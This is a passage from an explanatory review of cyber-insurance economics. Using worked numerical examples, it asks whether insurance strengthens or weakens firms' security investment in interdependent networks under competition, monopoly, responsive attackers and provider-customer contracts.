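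That is a small loss, but when cover is voluntary, the insurer also ends up with no customers. Once both firms protect themselves, neither faces any risk, so neither has a reason to pay 13 for a policy, and both cancel or never sign. The insurer's offer still makes protection the best reply to an unprotected neighbour. This follows from Bolot and Lelarge's payoffs, but they do not discuss why an insurer would keep the offer open.

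Voluntary cover also cannot get both firms to protect themselves when protection costs more than 46, however large the rebate and surcharge. Suppose protection costs a firm 50 and its neighbour is protected. The firm can drop both protection and cover and bear a cost of 46, with no surcharge because it is uninsured. If it stays protected, it pays 50 even if insurance is free. Getting both firms to protect at costs up to the efficient limit of 58.24 therefore takes compulsion or an insurer that pays firms to take cover.

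### Tipping a larger network

Bolot and Lelarge next consider a complete network, in which every agent has a link to every other. For each number k of other agents that protect themselves, there is a highest cost c_k at which one more agent will do so:

c_k = (P_N − P_S)L + π(P_N) − π(P_S),

where P_N and P_S are the probabilities of a breach without and with protection when k others protect, and π is the risk premium. They assume that c_k rises with k. An agent with cost c then needs some minimum number of others to protect before it will. If all agents have the same cost and the initial adopters are fewer than this number, they give up. If there are enough of them, everyone joins.

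Adding a third firm to the example, linked to both of the others, gives each firm a limit of 22.78 when neither of the other two protects, 31.50 when one does and 46 when both do. (A protected firm can still catch an infection and pass it on.) Suppose that protection costs the three firms 25, 30 and 45. Without insurance, and with no firm protected at the start, even the lowest cost is above the limit of 22.78, so no firm protects and each has a 65 percent chance of a breach.

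Now an insurer offers voluntary cover with γ = 1. The worst-case premium falls from 42 to 41 with protection and rises from 65.20 to 66.20 without it. The gap of 25.20 is just enough for the first firm to insure and protect itself. That raises the second firm's limit to 31.50, so it protects itself at a cost of 30. The third firm's limit is then 46 and its cost is 45, so it protects itself too. The rebate and surcharge of 1 move the network from no protection to full protection and cut the chance of a breach from 65 percent to zero.

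Bolot and Lelarge describe the same process for large populations with two curves. One gives the share of agents whose protection costs less than c, and the other gives the share that must already be protected before an agent with cost c will join. Adoption spreads until the curves meet. If costs come in clusters, the curves can meet several times, and adoption stops at the first meeting point even though a much higher one exists. A rebate that gets a few more agents past the gap in costs lets the rest join without one. Bolot and Lelarge say that the step from a finite network to smooth curves is heuristic, and they do not prove it.

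The chain reaction depends on firms being free to decline cover. In the three-firm example, the second and third firms protect themselves without insurance because their own risk has changed. If cover were compulsory at fixed worst-case premiums, the second firm would face a premium gap of 25.20 however many neighbours protected themselves, so it would never spend 30 on protection. Getting all three firms to protect themselves would require γ above 10.9. A compulsory scheme can therefore reach the efficient outcome, but only by giving each firm enough financial incentive to protect itself. A voluntary scheme can tip a network at low cost, but only as far as agents would go without insurance once their neighbours were protected. An insurer could get some of both benefits by recalculating premiums as the network became safer, but each customer's bill would then depend on other people's behaviour.

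### A hub and its neighbours

In a star-shaped network, one hub has links to all the other agents, the leaves, which have no links to each other. With n leaves, of which k protect themselves, the hub's probability of a breach is

protected: 1 − (1 − pq)^(n−k)

unprotected: p + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − pq)^(n−k)).

With ten unprotected leaves and the probabilities used so far, these are 89 and 94 percent. The hub is very likely to catch something from one of its leaves, so protection is worth only 3.41 to it. If protection costs the hub 30, it will protect itself only when at least nine of the ten leaves do. As the number of unprotected leaves grows, the hub's motive to protect itself disappears.

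A leaf has more reason to protect itself when the hub does, because infections from other leaves can reach it only through the hub. Bolot and Lelarge expect poorly connected agents to imitate their best-connected neighbour, and suggest that insurance could start a cascade of self-protection by getting the hubs to protect themselves first. They leave the precise analysis to later work.

Pushing the hub to protect itself does little to encourage a leaf to do the same while the other leaves are unprotected. In that case, the hub's protection raises a leaf's limit only from 20.9 to 22.2. It stops only direct breaches, so the hub still catches an infection from the other nine leaves 87 percent of the time. If those nine are protected, the hub's protection raises the limit from 34.24 to 46. Pushing the hub is also expensive. In an example with compulsory cover and an equal rebate and surcharge,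 protection costs the hub 30 and no leaf is protected. To persuade the hub to protect itself, an insurer would have to charge it about 106 if it stayed unprotected, which is more than the 100 it stands to lose.

### Networks with many kinds of agents

Most networks are neither complete nor stars. *Security Adoption and Influence of Cyber-insurance Market in Heterogeneous Networks* (Yang and Lui, 2014) studies large networks whose members, called nodes, have different numbers of connections. Each node knows how many connections it has and how connections are distributed across the network, but not who is connected to whom.

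An infection starts at an unprotected node with probability p₊ and at a protected one with the lower probability p₋, so protection is imperfect. An infected node passes the infection to each neighbour with probability q. Let ρ be the probability that a neighbour catches the infection without the node's help. A node with k connections stays healthy only if no infection starts there and none arrives from any of its k neighbours, each of which spares it with probability 1 − qρ. Its probability of infection is therefore

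unprotected: 1 − (1 − p₊)(1 − qρ)^k

protected: 1 − (1 − p₋)(1 − qρ)^k.

The same reasoning applies to the neighbour and its other connections, so ρ has to satisfy

ρ = 1 − Σ_j w_j · [1 − p₊ + λ_(j+1)(p₊ − p₋)] · (1 − qρ)^j.

Here w_j is the share of neighbours that have j connections besides the one to the node, and λ_(j+1) is the share of nodes with j + 1 connections that protect themselves. The equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1, and ρ falls as more nodes protect themselves. Yang and Lui tested the approach on simulated networks of 10,000 nodes and about 30,000 links, and the predicted infection rates closely matched those in the simulations.

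Subtracting one probability from the other gives the benefit of protection:

(p₊ − p₋)(1 − qρ)^k.

Protection reduces a node's infection probability by less as k grows, because it closes only one way in and a well-connected node has many others. Yang and Lui use networks in which nodes have between 3 and 13 connections and most have few. With p₊ = 0.3, p₋ = 0.2, q = 0.15 and nobody protected, ρ is about 0.48. Protection then lowers the infection probability from 44 to 36 percent for a node with 3 connections, but only from 74 to 70 percent for a node with 13.

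Well-connected nodes may still protect themselves more often if they have more to lose. In Yang and Lui's simulations, wealth and possible losses grow with the number of connections. Adoption rises with the number of connections when q is 0.05, rises and then falls when q is 0.10, and falls when q is 0.15. Well-connected nodes also react more strongly when others protect themselves, since the relative gain from a fall in ρ is proportional to k. Yang and Lui show that tipping can therefore start with nodes that have few connections, which then make protection worthwhile for the hubs, or with hubs that have large possible losses. This is more cautious than the idea that everyone copies the hub, and it fits the star example better.

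### When competition need not hurt

Fair premiums can strengthen the motive to protect in an interdependent network, although Bolot and Lelarge write as if they always weaken it. In their own star network, the fair premiums for a hub with ten unprotected leaves differ by 4.30 depending on whether the hub protects itself, while protection is worth only 3.41 to the hub without insurance. According to Yang and Lui, Bolot and Lelarge concluded in their 2009 paper that a competitive market encourages protection if insurers can observe it. Yang and Lui find that this is only sometimes true.

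In their model, competition forces insurers to charge each node its expected loss, given its connections and whether it protects itself. Nodes respond by buying full cover. The question is then whether a node gains more from cover when it is protected or when it isn't. Yang and Lui answer it with the function

r(x) = u(w − xL) + x(u(w) − u(w − L)),

where w is the node's wealth, u is the value it puts on wealth and x is its probability of infection. Apart from a constant, r measures how much better off fair cover makes the node. Like the risk premium, r is lowest when infection is impossible or certain, and it has a single peak in between. For a node that could lose half its wealth, with the degree of risk aversion used in the simulations, the peak is at about 0.54.

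Competitive insurance encourages protection when r is higher at the protected probability than at the unprotected one. This can happen only if the unprotected probability is past the peak of r, so initial security must be poor. Protection must also be of limited quality, because a node that it made almost safe would gain little from insurance, and the availability of insurance would then favour staying unprotected.

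Infection probabilities rise with connections, so well-connected nodes meet the condition more easily. With the figures above, self-protection lowers the infection probability of a node with 3 connections from 44 to 36 percent. Both values are below the peak, so fair insurance weakens the node's motive to protect itself. For a node with 13 connections, the probability falls from 74 to 70 percent, both above the peak, and fair insurance strengthens that motive.

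In Yang and Lui's simulations, insurance lowers adoption by every kind of node when p₊ = 0.3, p₋ = 0.2 and q = 0.02, and raises it for every kind when p₊ = 0.8 and p₋ = 0.7. In a third case, it lowers adoption by nodes with few connections and raises it for the rest. The paper gives p₊ = 0.8 and p₋ = 0.7 for this case too, with q = 0.15, but both values lie above the peak for every node, so Yang and Lui probably meant 0.3 and 0.2.

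These conditions mean that competitive insurance helps most with nodes that will probably be infected anyway and for which protection does little. The extra protection still lowers ρ a little for everyone else, but this effect is much weaker than in the tipping story. Yang and Lui also compare the incentives while holding the neighbours' behaviour fixed, and do not work out in general how the whole equilibrium shifts.

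### What the argument needs

All of these gains depend on the insurer being able to observe whether agents protect themselves. Yang and Lui show that if it can't, insurance at best leaves security unchanged, and only if the insurer limits cover. For example, if an agent can spend 10 to cut its probability of losing 100 from 0.4 to 0.2, and pays the same premium whether or not it does, protection remains worthwhile as long as the policy pays no more than about 52 of the 100. The agent is then better off than with no insurance, but no more secure. Huang and Cornell assume that this problem does not arise. Whether real insurers can observe enough is an empirical question.

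Outside the special conditions that Yang and Lui describe, the insurer must also be able to charge some customers more than their expected loss. In the two-firm example, an unprotected firm pays 59 for cover that costs the insurer at most 52 on average. A rival could offer the same cover for 55 and still make money, so the scheme seems to need a monopoly or a regulator.

The tipping argument also assumes that protection becomes more valuable as others adopt it. This fits a worm, since securing one firm's systems does little good while its neighbours keep infecting it. *Modeling and pricing cybersecurity insurance with information asymmetry* (Hu, Ren and Zhang, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption. In its model of a single insurer that cannot observe effort, a firm's effective protection is its own effort plus a share of each neighbour's, and every extra unit helps less than the last.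 Premium discounts still raise effort and generous cover lowers it, but a firm does less itself when its neighbours protect themselves. For instance, if a shared mail provider filters out most malicious messages, a client's own filter has less to catch. With measures like that, paying one firm to protect itself leads its neighbours to do less, so the insurer has to keep paying every firm.

Nearly all of this work represents attackers only as fixed probabilities. In *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017), Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams model attackers who respond to the defences they meet. They conclude that insurance is then unlikely to coordinate firms' security and may weaken it.

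## The case that competing insurers leave networks less secure

An insurer can offer rebates to protected firms and charge unprotected ones extra only until a rival undercuts the surcharge. Competition pushes each premium down towards the customer's own expected loss. Several economists argue that insurance at such prices usually weakens protection, even when insurers can see exactly what their customers do.

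### A network summed up by its average

The best-known model of this kind comes from Shetty, Schwartz and colleagues (2009), in *Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security*. A user's probability of a breach depends on its own security and on the security of the network as a whole. Marotta, Martinelli and colleagues, in *Cyber-Insurance Survey*, write this out as a product:

p_i = v_i · v̄,

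where v_i is user i's own vulnerability, between 0 and 1, and v̄ is the average vulnerability of all users. A user who halves its vulnerability halves its own risk and also makes everyone else slightly safer. In a large network it barely moves the average, so it treats v̄ as fixed and ignores the second effect.

Insurers also take network security as given, because each is too small to affect the average. Galina Schwartz, one of the model's creators, sets out the rules of competition in a later version, *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Cyber-(Physical) Insurance Contracts* (2017). Each insurer offers one contract or none. In equilibrium, every contract at least breaks even, no newcomer could enter at a profit, and no existing insurer could earn more by changing its offer.

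In Shetty and colleagues' model, if insurers can see and enforce protection, each contract states how much protection the buyer must have, and the only equilibrium is full cover. Users are better off than without insurance, but for most parameter values the network is less secure. If insurers can't see protection, then for most parameter values there is no equilibrium and no insurance market. Where a market exists, it covers only a small part of the damage, and the network is again less secure than without insurance.

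To see where the first result comes from, suppose a breach costs 100, the risk premium is 25x(1 − x) as before, and reducing vulnerability to v costs 50(1 − v)². An uninsured user improves its security until the cost of a further improvement equals the reduction it brings in expected loss plus risk premium. With full cover at a fair premium, the user no longer bears the risk premium and counts only the reduction in expected loss. As with a single agent, this weakens the motive to protect if the probability of a breach is below one half and strengthens it if the probability is above one half. For most users the probability of a serious breach is presumably below one half, so the weaker motive is the more relevant case.

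| Arrangement | Share of the loss covered | Probability of a breach | Total cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | None | 22% | 40.3 |
| Competing insurers that see protection | All | 25% | 37.5 |
| Competing insurers that cannot see protection | 22% | 29% | 43.0 |
| Users agree on protection and buy full fair cover | All | 11% | 33.3 |

With visible protection, users gain 2.8 each, although breaches become more common. With hidden protection, a market exists in this illustration and has the features that Shetty and colleagues describe, but it leaves everyone worse off than they would be without insurance. Each user still buys a policy, since a user who refused cover would bear 43.9 because the others' weaker protection has already raised the average.

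### Two firms and competing insurers

The same mechanism appears in the two-firm example, where an unprotected firm suffers a direct breach with probability 0.4, a breached firm infects the other with probability 0.5, and a breach costs 100. Competing insurers who can see whether a firm is protected charge each firm its expected loss. If the neighbour protects, the premium is 0 for a protected firm and 40 for an unprotected one. If the neighbour does not, the premiums are 20 and 52.

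A firm with a protected neighbour therefore protects only if the cost c is below 40, compared with 46 without insurance. With an unprotected neighbour, the limit falls from 34.24 to 32, as it did under compulsory cover without rebates. Each limit falls by the amount that protection reduced the firm's risk premium when it was uninsured.

Suppose protection costs c = 43. Without insurance, both firms protecting is an equilibrium, because stopping would cost a firm 46. Once fair insurance is available, a firm that stops while the other still protects pays a premium of only 40. Both firms therefore stop, and their premiums rise to 52. The probability of a breach rises from zero to 52 percent, and each firm pays 9 more than when both protected. If the firms had started in the other equilibrium, where neither protects, insurance would have left security unchanged and saved each of them 6.24.

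At c = 48, neither firm protects itself even without insurance. Insurance lowers each firm's cost from 58.24 to 52 without changing the probability of a breach, so welfare rises.

Competing insurers reduce security in only two ranges of c. Between 40 and 46, the outcome in which both firms protect is no longer possible. Between 32 and 34.24, both firms would certainly protect without insurance, but with it, neither may protect. At other values of c, competing insurers do not change protection. The example hides small changes because firms can only protect fully or not at all. When users can vary protection smoothly, as in the averaging model, nearly everyone adjusts a little.

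### When insurers cannot see protection

Now suppose that c = 30 and insurers can't tell whether a firm protects itself. Without insurance, both firms protect and face no risk. A firm with full cover would stop protecting to save the 30, and its probability of a breach would then be 40 percent, so an insurer would have to charge at least 40 for the policy. No firm will pay 40 to avoid spending 30, so the insurer sells nothing.

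This is the simplest form of the missing market, and it is harmless here, but the example has a second equilibrium. If the neighbour has bought full cover and stopped protecting, a firm that protects alone and goes uninsured bears 30 + 24 = 54, while full cover costs 52. The firm therefore buys full cover and stops protecting too. Neither firm then has a reason to change, so the insurance market can persist even though it could not start while both firms were protecting.

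Insurers can sometimes keep a customer protecting itself by covering only part of the loss. In one example, protection costs firm A 50 and firm B 25. A never protects itself, so B has a 20 percent chance of catching a breach from A even when B is protected. B would like to insure that risk. If its policy pays 25 of a loss of 100, at a fair premium of 5, B bears 47.25 with protection and 47.51 without, so it keeps protecting itself. If the policy paid 26, B would stop, so an insurer can cover only a quarter of the loss if B is to stay protected.

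Such a limit works only if B cannot buy a second quarter elsewhere, so the contracts in Schwartz's version forbid extra cover. She also proves that, for a given level of network security, any policy that pays out more than its premium lowers the buyer's own best level of protection. Insurers must price for this lower level. Only one contract at each level of network security breaks even and fits what buyers will do, and it offers less cover the more secure the network is. When insurers cannot observe protection, the market therefore has to give up most of its cover to keep the network secure, or most of its security to keep cover.

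### Attackers who respond

So far the probability of attack has been fixed. In *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*, Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams let attackers enter and leave. Each attacker pays a fixed cost to launch attacks, the first to break into a firm takes the whole reward, and attackers keep entering until the expected reward just covers the cost. They can't choose their victims precisely, since a phishing campaign catches whoever clicks. The paper argues that cybercriminals switch occupations more easily than burglars do, because a programmer can move between malware and ordinary software.

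In the model, one firm's protection helps another even if their computers never connect, because it makes attacking less profitable. Insurers can audit every firm's spending, so the results do not depend on hidden carelessness.

The paper's numerical example uses identical firms. With n attackers per firm, a firm that spends x on protection has a breach probability of

e^(−0.035x) · √n.

An attacker's reward is twice its cost, so the number of attackers per firm is twice the breach probability. If every firm spends x, the breach probability is 2e^(−0.07x). An extra unit of spending by one firm cuts its own risk by about 3.5 percent, but an extra unit by every firm cuts everyone's risk by about 7 percent, because attackers leave. Each firm ignores the half of this reduction that comes from attackers leaving when it decides how much to spend.

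A breach costs 110, more than a firm's initial wealth of 100. Solving the model with these figures gives the following.

| Arrangement | Spending on protection | Probability of a breach | Attackers per firm | Premium | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 32.9 | 20% | 0.40 | None | 66.6 |
| Fair premiums from competing insurers | 29.2 | 26% | 0.52 | 28.6 | 57.7 |
| A single profit-seeking insurer | 29.2 | 26% | 0.52 | 41.2 | 70.3 |
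| Protection set by a regulator, with fair premiums | 39.1 | 13% | 0.26 | 14.3 | 53.4 |

(The total cost is the sure payment that a firm would find just as bad as its actual position, so it includes the dislike of risk.)

Actuarially fair insurance cuts firms' spending on protection by about a ninth and attracts 30 percent more attackers. Firms are still better off, because they value the certainty more than they lose from the extra breaches.

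The third row shows what the paper calls the insurance trap. Once all firms have bought cover and reduced their protection, a firm that cancels its policy faces the larger number of attackers. It would bear 70.3, compared with 66.6 before insurance existed. A monopolist can therefore raise the premium from 28.6 to just under 41.2 without losing a customer, although every firm would then be worse off than if nobody had ever insured.

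Massacci and colleagues go further and describe the monopolist as lowering the required protection to make the environment more dangerous and its policies more attractive. They prove only that the monopolist requires less protection than uninsured firms would choose, which holds in the example. But if a firm that refuses the contract can pick its own best level of protection, the most profitable requirement is 29.2, the same as under fair insurance. In this example, the monopolist makes firms poorer but leaves the network no less secure than competition does.

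For firms like those in the example, the theorem on fair premiums holds only when losses are large and risk aversion is weak compared with the effectiveness of protection. With the other figures unchanged, insurance lowers protection only if a breach costs more than about 64. At a loss of 60, it raises protection very slightly, because the uninsured breach probability is then close to one half. The paper's opening claim that insurance reduces total investment is broader than this result.

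Inequality among firms makes things worse for the smaller ones. If a few large companies are lucrative targets and many small, owner-run firms are hardly worth attacking, attackers drawn by the large companies' data also hit the small firms, because they can't tell the two apart beforehand. Small firms' owners also tend to be more risk-averse, so a monopolist can charge them proportionally more. The result depends on random targeting, since attackers who could tell the firms apart would leave the unprofitable ones alone.

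### Contagion weakens both motives

Marotta and colleagues also summarise a model by Ogut and colleagues, in which insurers can again observe firms' protection perfectly and firms choose how much cover to buy. Firms invest less in protection as their risks become more interdependent. In the two-firm example with fair premiums, a firm with an unprotected neighbour protects itself if c is below 40 when there is no contagion, below 32 when infection spreads half the time, and below 24 when it always spreads.

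Cover does not make up for the lost protection. Shim (2010), in *Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security*, finds that when one firm's protection helps others, firms buy the same amount of insurance as isolated firms or less. The insurer's mark-up is one possible cause. If insurers charge 10 percent above the fair premium, an unprotected firm on its own does best to insure about 67 percent of its loss. An unprotected neighbour raises the firm's probability of a breach from 0.4 to 0.52 and lowers the best share to about 58 percent. The share falls because the mark-up grows in proportion to the expected loss, while the risk premium, the extra amount a firm would pay to avoid the risk, hardly grows.

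Ogut and colleagues find that protection rises as the insurance market becomes less competitive, although at some point customers begin to buy less cover. In the example, with a 10 percent mark-up and a protected neighbour, going without protection costs a firm at least 43.3, compared with 40 under fair cover. At c = 43, both firms can therefore go on protecting each other, which they could not do if insurers were perfectly competitive. More expensive cover restores some of the motive to protect that cheap cover removed, but it leaves firms with more risk.

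Lower protection is not always a loss. Shim separates untargeted attacks, such as worms, from targeted ones, where protection diverts the attacker to another firm, as in the weakest-target games. Firms overspend on protection against targeted attacks as they try to outdo one another, and insurance partly corrects this. They underspend on protection against untargeted attacks, and insurance makes this worse. Zhao, Xue and Whinston (2013), in *Managing Interdependent Information Security Risks*, call insurance ineffective against the inefficiency that interdependence causes.

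Surveys of the literature also tend to support this view. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) reports that in most models insurance adds no incentive to protect. In Marotta and colleagues' table of competitive markets, the only exception is a partial one, which Yang and Lui found where the available protection is of limited quality. Most of these models share much of their structure, including the assumption that buyers know their own breach probabilities, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent findings would be.

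### Writing protection into the contract

In the first result of Shetty and colleagues, security falls for most parameter values even though insurers can set security requirements as well as prices. An insurer can, for example, refuse to cover a firm that doesn't patch its servers or require a second login step. The result assumes that insurers enforce such requirements perfectly and at no cost.

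The argument depends on how much protection a competing insurer would choose to require. If c = 43 and two insurers each cover one of the firms and require protection, both firms pay 43 for protection and nothing for cover, since neither faces any risk. A rival now offers the first firm a policy without that requirement for 41. The firm saves 2, and the rival expects to pay out only 40 because the second firm is still protected. But the second firm then faces 43 plus a premium of 20 if it stays protected, against 52 for cover without protection, so it drops protection too. The rival's expected payout rises to 52, and it has to raise its price.

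A single insurer that could count on keeping both firms as customers would prevent this by requiring protection, since the pair's total cost is 86 with protection and 104 without it. For an insurer that covers only one of the firms, requiring protection costs its customer 43 and saves only 40, because the rest of the benefit goes to the other firm and its insurer. Better inspections don't solve this problem, because a competing insurer gains nothing when another insurer's customers are safer.

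A regulator could set the security requirement for everyone. This works well in the model of Massacci and colleagues, as the last row of their example shows, because the rule accounts for the attackers who leave and insurance covers the remaining risk. Even then, insurance lowers firms' costs but makes breaches more likely. Without insurance, the regulator would do best to require spending of 45.4, which gives a breach probability of about 8 percent. With insurance, it should require only 39.1 and accept a probability of 13 percent, because a breach now hurts a firm less, and each firm's total cost falls from 60.9 to 53.4. A required minimum does less where insurers cannot observe how well firms protect themselves. Marotta and colleagues report that in the models of Shetty, Schwartz and their co-authors, it does not make insurance an incentive to protect.

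Ogut and colleagues found that firms protect themselves more than is good for the group under a different rule, which makes them pay for the infections they pass on. In the two-firm example with fair cover for both kinds of cost, a firm that drops protection while its neighbour is protected would pay 40 for its own risk and 20 for its neighbour's. It would therefore keep protecting itself at any cost up to 60, although the pair would be better off with neither protected if protection cost each firm more than 52.

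Zhao and colleagues consider two alternatives to insurance. In risk pooling, firms share one another's losses, and with managed security services, they hand their protection to a specialist. According to Marotta and colleagues, pooling can reduce excessive spending but does not encourage firms that spend too little to spend more. If all firms outsource to the same provider, however, investment reaches the socially best level, because a provider responsible for the whole network takes every firm's losses into account.

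## The case that the result depends on the insurer's powers

A company that runs security for a whole network bears every loss, so it has a reason to stop infections wherever they start. An insurer would have the same reason if it covered the whole network and could be sure of keeping its customers. On this third view, the effect of insurance on security depends on the insurer's market position and powers. Competing insurers usually weaken protection because each ignores the safety of the others' customers. An insurer that covers the whole network can strengthen protection if the law or the contract gives it the means.

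### One insurer for both firms

Take the two-firm example again, with protection costing c = 48. Neither firm buys it at that price, with or without fair insurance.

Once insurers carry the risk, the pair's total cost is the cost of protection plus the expected losses. It is 96 if both firms protect themselves, 104 if neither does, and 108 if only one does (48 for protection, 20 for the protected firm's expected loss and 40 for its neighbour's). Protecting both is therefore cheapest as long as protection costs no more than 52 per firm. Without insurance the limit was 58.24, because protection also reduced the firms' uncertainty, which insurance now removes.

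A single insurer can bring this about by charging a protected firm 10 and an unprotected one 62. These are the worst-case premiums of 20 and 52, with a rebate of 10 for the protected firm and a surcharge of 10 for the unprotected one. A firm then pays 58 in all with protection and 62 without it, whatever its neighbour does, so both firms protect themselves. Nobody files a claim, and the insurer has 20 left over. If it returns 10 to each firm, each has paid 48, 4 less than fair cover would cost if neither were protected.

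The insurer has to return the money without removing the firms' incentive to protect themselves. If it promises both firms a fixed refund of 10 whatever they do, the gap between the premiums stays at 52. If it instead split whatever remained after claims, an unprotected firm would get back part of its own surcharge. A firm with an unprotected neighbour would then pay 52 whether or not it protected itself, so it would have no reason to do so.

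With identical firms, the insurer does not need to know c, because a gap of 52 makes them protect themselves exactly when that is best for the pair. With unequal firms, the same gap can lead to too much protection or too little. If protection costs A 80 and B 48, A never protects itself, and B should not either, since the total cost is 104 with neither protected and 108 with only B protected. B protects itself anyway because 48 is less than the gap. If protection costs A 30 and B 55, protecting both would cost 85 in total, compared with 90 for protecting only A, but B declines because 55 is more than the gap.

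### A compulsory monopoly

Hofmann (2007), in *Internalizing externalities of loss prevention through insurance monopoly*, worked out what a single insurer could do with a large population whose protection costs differ. Protection removes an agent's direct risk p but not its indirect risk q(x), which rises with the share x of agents who go unprotected. The law obliges everyone to buy full cover from one insurer and caps that insurer's expected profit. The premiums are

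protected: q(x)·L − δ

unprotected: [p + (1 − p)·q(x)]·L + γ,

where δ is a rebate on the fair premium and γ a surcharge. An agent protects itself if its cost is below p(1 − q(x))L + γ + δ. The insurer chooses the sum γ + δ to put this limit at the socially best level, and then divides the sum between rebate and surcharge so that it earns the profit allowed.

To see the size of the effect, take p = 0.4, L = 100 and q(x) = 0.2x, with protection costs spread evenly between 0 and 100.

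| Arrangement | An agent protects itself if its cost is below | Share protected | Average probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 38.6 | 39% | 34% |
| Fair premiums | 34.8 | 35% | 36% |
| Compulsory monopoly, no profit | 52.4 | 52% | 27% |

The monopolist charges protected agents 1.8 and unprotected ones 54.2. At that level of protection the fair premiums would be 9.5 and 45.7.

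Hofmann's insurer knows how protection costs are distributed across the population, but not what any particular agent's cost is. It doesn't need each agent's cost because agents sort themselves by choosing between two premiums. The insurer must have proof of protection, which Hofmann assumes protected agents supply freely to get the lower premium. A surcharge alone can also reach the best level, but a rebate alone would lose the insurer money.

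Hofmann's evidence comes from Swiss building insurance. In 19 of the 26 cantons, the law requires house owners to buy fire and natural-catastrophe cover from a cantonal monopoly, while private companies sell it in the other seven. According to the studies she cites, claims are lower and spending on prevention is higher under the monopolies. This fits her theory, but a monopoly insurer may also invest in collective prevention, such as general fire protection, which could lower claims without any rebate or surcharge. Fire precautions are also easier to inspect than a company's patching.

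A single insurer is not enough by itself. *Pricing and Investments in Internet Security* (Pal and Golubchik, 2011) models identical users who all buy full cover from one insurer with complete information, at premiums equal to their expected losses. Users who cooperated still invested more efficiently than users who did not. In the two-firm example, a single insurer charging fair premiums would also leave the firms' limits at 40 and 32, the same as under competition.

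In a 2014 market analysis, Pal, Golubchik and two co-authors found that a monopolist insurer improves security in their model if it can offer different contracts to different users, but not if it offers everyone the same contract. Khalili, Liu and Romanosky point out in *Embracing and Controlling Risk Dependency in Cyber-insurance Policy Underwriting* that the monopolist in this line of work is neutral about profit. That raises the question of who would want to run such an insurer.

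### How much of the network an insurer must cover

Monopoly and perfect competition are extremes, and a model of large networks helps to fill in the middle. Schwartz and Sastry (2014), in *Cyber-insurance framework for large scale interdependent networks*, are one source of the breach formula that Schwartz (2016), in *Managing risks in large scale interdependent CPS*, simplifies for a network with very many members:

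B_i = 1 − s_i·[1 − q·(1 − s̄)].

Here s_i is the probability that firm i escapes a direct breach, s̄ is its average across the network, and q measures how strongly the network transmits infections. As in the averaging model of Shetty and colleagues, no single firm can noticeably change the average.

Let s be 1 for a protected firm and 0.6 for an unprotected one, with q = 0.5. An unprotected firm then has a 40 percent chance of a breach if every other firm is protected and a 52 percent chance if no other firm is. A protected firm has a 20 percent chance if no other firm is protected. These are the figures from the two-firm example, with "every other firm" in place of the other firm.

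Suppose that one insurer covers a share m of this network, that protection costs 48, and that all the other firms are protected. If the insurer lets its own customers go unprotected, each faces an expected loss of 40 + 12m, because they can infect one another. Requiring protection is cheaper only if 40 + 12m is above 48, so the insurer must cover more than two-thirds of the network. If protection costs 44, it must cover more than one-third.

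Schwartz and Sastry's own work on insurance takes the opposite extreme, with m practically zero in the version that Schwartz presented in 2017. Their result, that cover weakens protection, is compatible with Hofmann's because the two models describe insurers with different market shares, and only in Hofmann's must customers buy insurance.

### Customers who can leave

At c = 48, staying in the single insurer's scheme costs each of the two firms 48. Either firm could instead quit, stop protecting itself and buy fair cover elsewhere for 40, since its neighbour is still protected. No division of the costs would keep both firms in the scheme, because it could charge them at most 80 together and their protection alone costs 96.

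The firm that leaves pays 40 only if its neighbour carries on as before. If the neighbour can respond, it will stop protecting itself too, because protection costs 48 and saves only 32 next to an unprotected firm. The firm that left would then pay 52, so two firms that can foresee this might both stay. In the large network the threat of such a response is not credible, because one departure hardly changes anyone else's risk and the remaining members still do better as a group by protecting themselves. The firm that left goes on paying 40.

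Parinaz Naghizadeh and Mingyan Liu studied the conflict in a more general setting, where self-interested agents choose how much to invest and each agent's investment benefits the others. According to La (2017), in *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security*, they designed a scheme that leads the agents to invest at the socially efficient level, but it is not individually rational, meaning that some agents would do better to stay out. La called it an open problem whether any scheme could be efficient, give participants no reason to deviate and make everyone willing to join.

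The two-firm scheme fails because it has to cover its own costs and because a firm that leaves still benefits from the other's protection. A government could keep both firms in by contributing a little over 16. An internet provider could do the same by disconnecting unprotected subscribers, though that would be another form of compulsion.

A voluntary scheme may still improve on having no insurance, since that is much easier than reaching efficiency. Contracts between a provider and its customers, and contracts based on an assessment of each buyer, are meant to achieve this improvement rather than efficiency.

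### Insuring a provider with its customers

Suppose B is a service provider, such as a hosting company, and A is its customer. Protection costs A 30 and B 48. At fair premiums, A protects itself and pays a premium of 20 for the risk it catches from B, while B goes unprotected and pays a premium of 40. B will protect itself if the insurer gives it a discount of just over 8. (B's fair premium would then be zero, so the discount is really a payment.) B's protection removes A's expected loss of 20, so an insurer that covers both firms and has already sold A its policy for 20 keeps almost 12.

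An insurer that covers only A cannot lower B's premium in return for B protecting itself. It could pay B directly, but it would then have to check the security of a firm it does not insure. Even an insurer that covers both firms can profit from B's protection only while A's policy lasts, because once B is protected, A faces no risk and a rival can offer A cover for next to nothing.

Khalili and colleagues built this idea into the formula that insurers commonly use, which multiplies a base premium by factors such as industry and security. They compared the discounts a provider's insurer would offer for better security in three situations. In their example, the provider and its only customer are both very large companies, each with a base premium of $52,000, and a breach at the provider interrupts the customer's business half the time.

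| Who insures the provider | Best discount for the insurer |
|---|---|
| An insurer that bears only the provider's losses | $15,900 |
| An insurer that must also repay the customer's insurer when a loss can be traced to the provider | $16,400 |
| An insurer that covers both companies | $19,600 |

In a similar example, setting the two policies jointly cuts the provider's chance of a breach from about 0.30 to 0.24 percent and lowers total costs by $875. The insurer keeps $852 of this. The provider gains $17 and its customer $6, so both would accept the arrangement but have little reason to seek it out. The best discount rises with the number of downstream customers, because each improvement at the provider protects more of the insurer's policies.

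The loss sizes in these examples come from insurance claims, but Khalili and colleagues had no data on how security spending changes the chance of a breach, and they call the curves they chose for this somewhat arbitrary. They also checked whether the discount would cover the security improvement it is meant to fund. For a technology provider with revenue of $5 million to $10 million, a plausible discount is $2,625, about a week and a half of an experienced security employee's salary. That might be enough to install some overdue patches, but it would not rebuild a weak security programme.

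Insurers often avoid covering firms that depend on each other, partly because one incident could bring many claims at once. Khalili and colleagues accept this concern, but their model measures only average profit, so it cannot show how much of this added risk an insurer should accept in return for $852 in average profit.

### Assessing protection before setting the price

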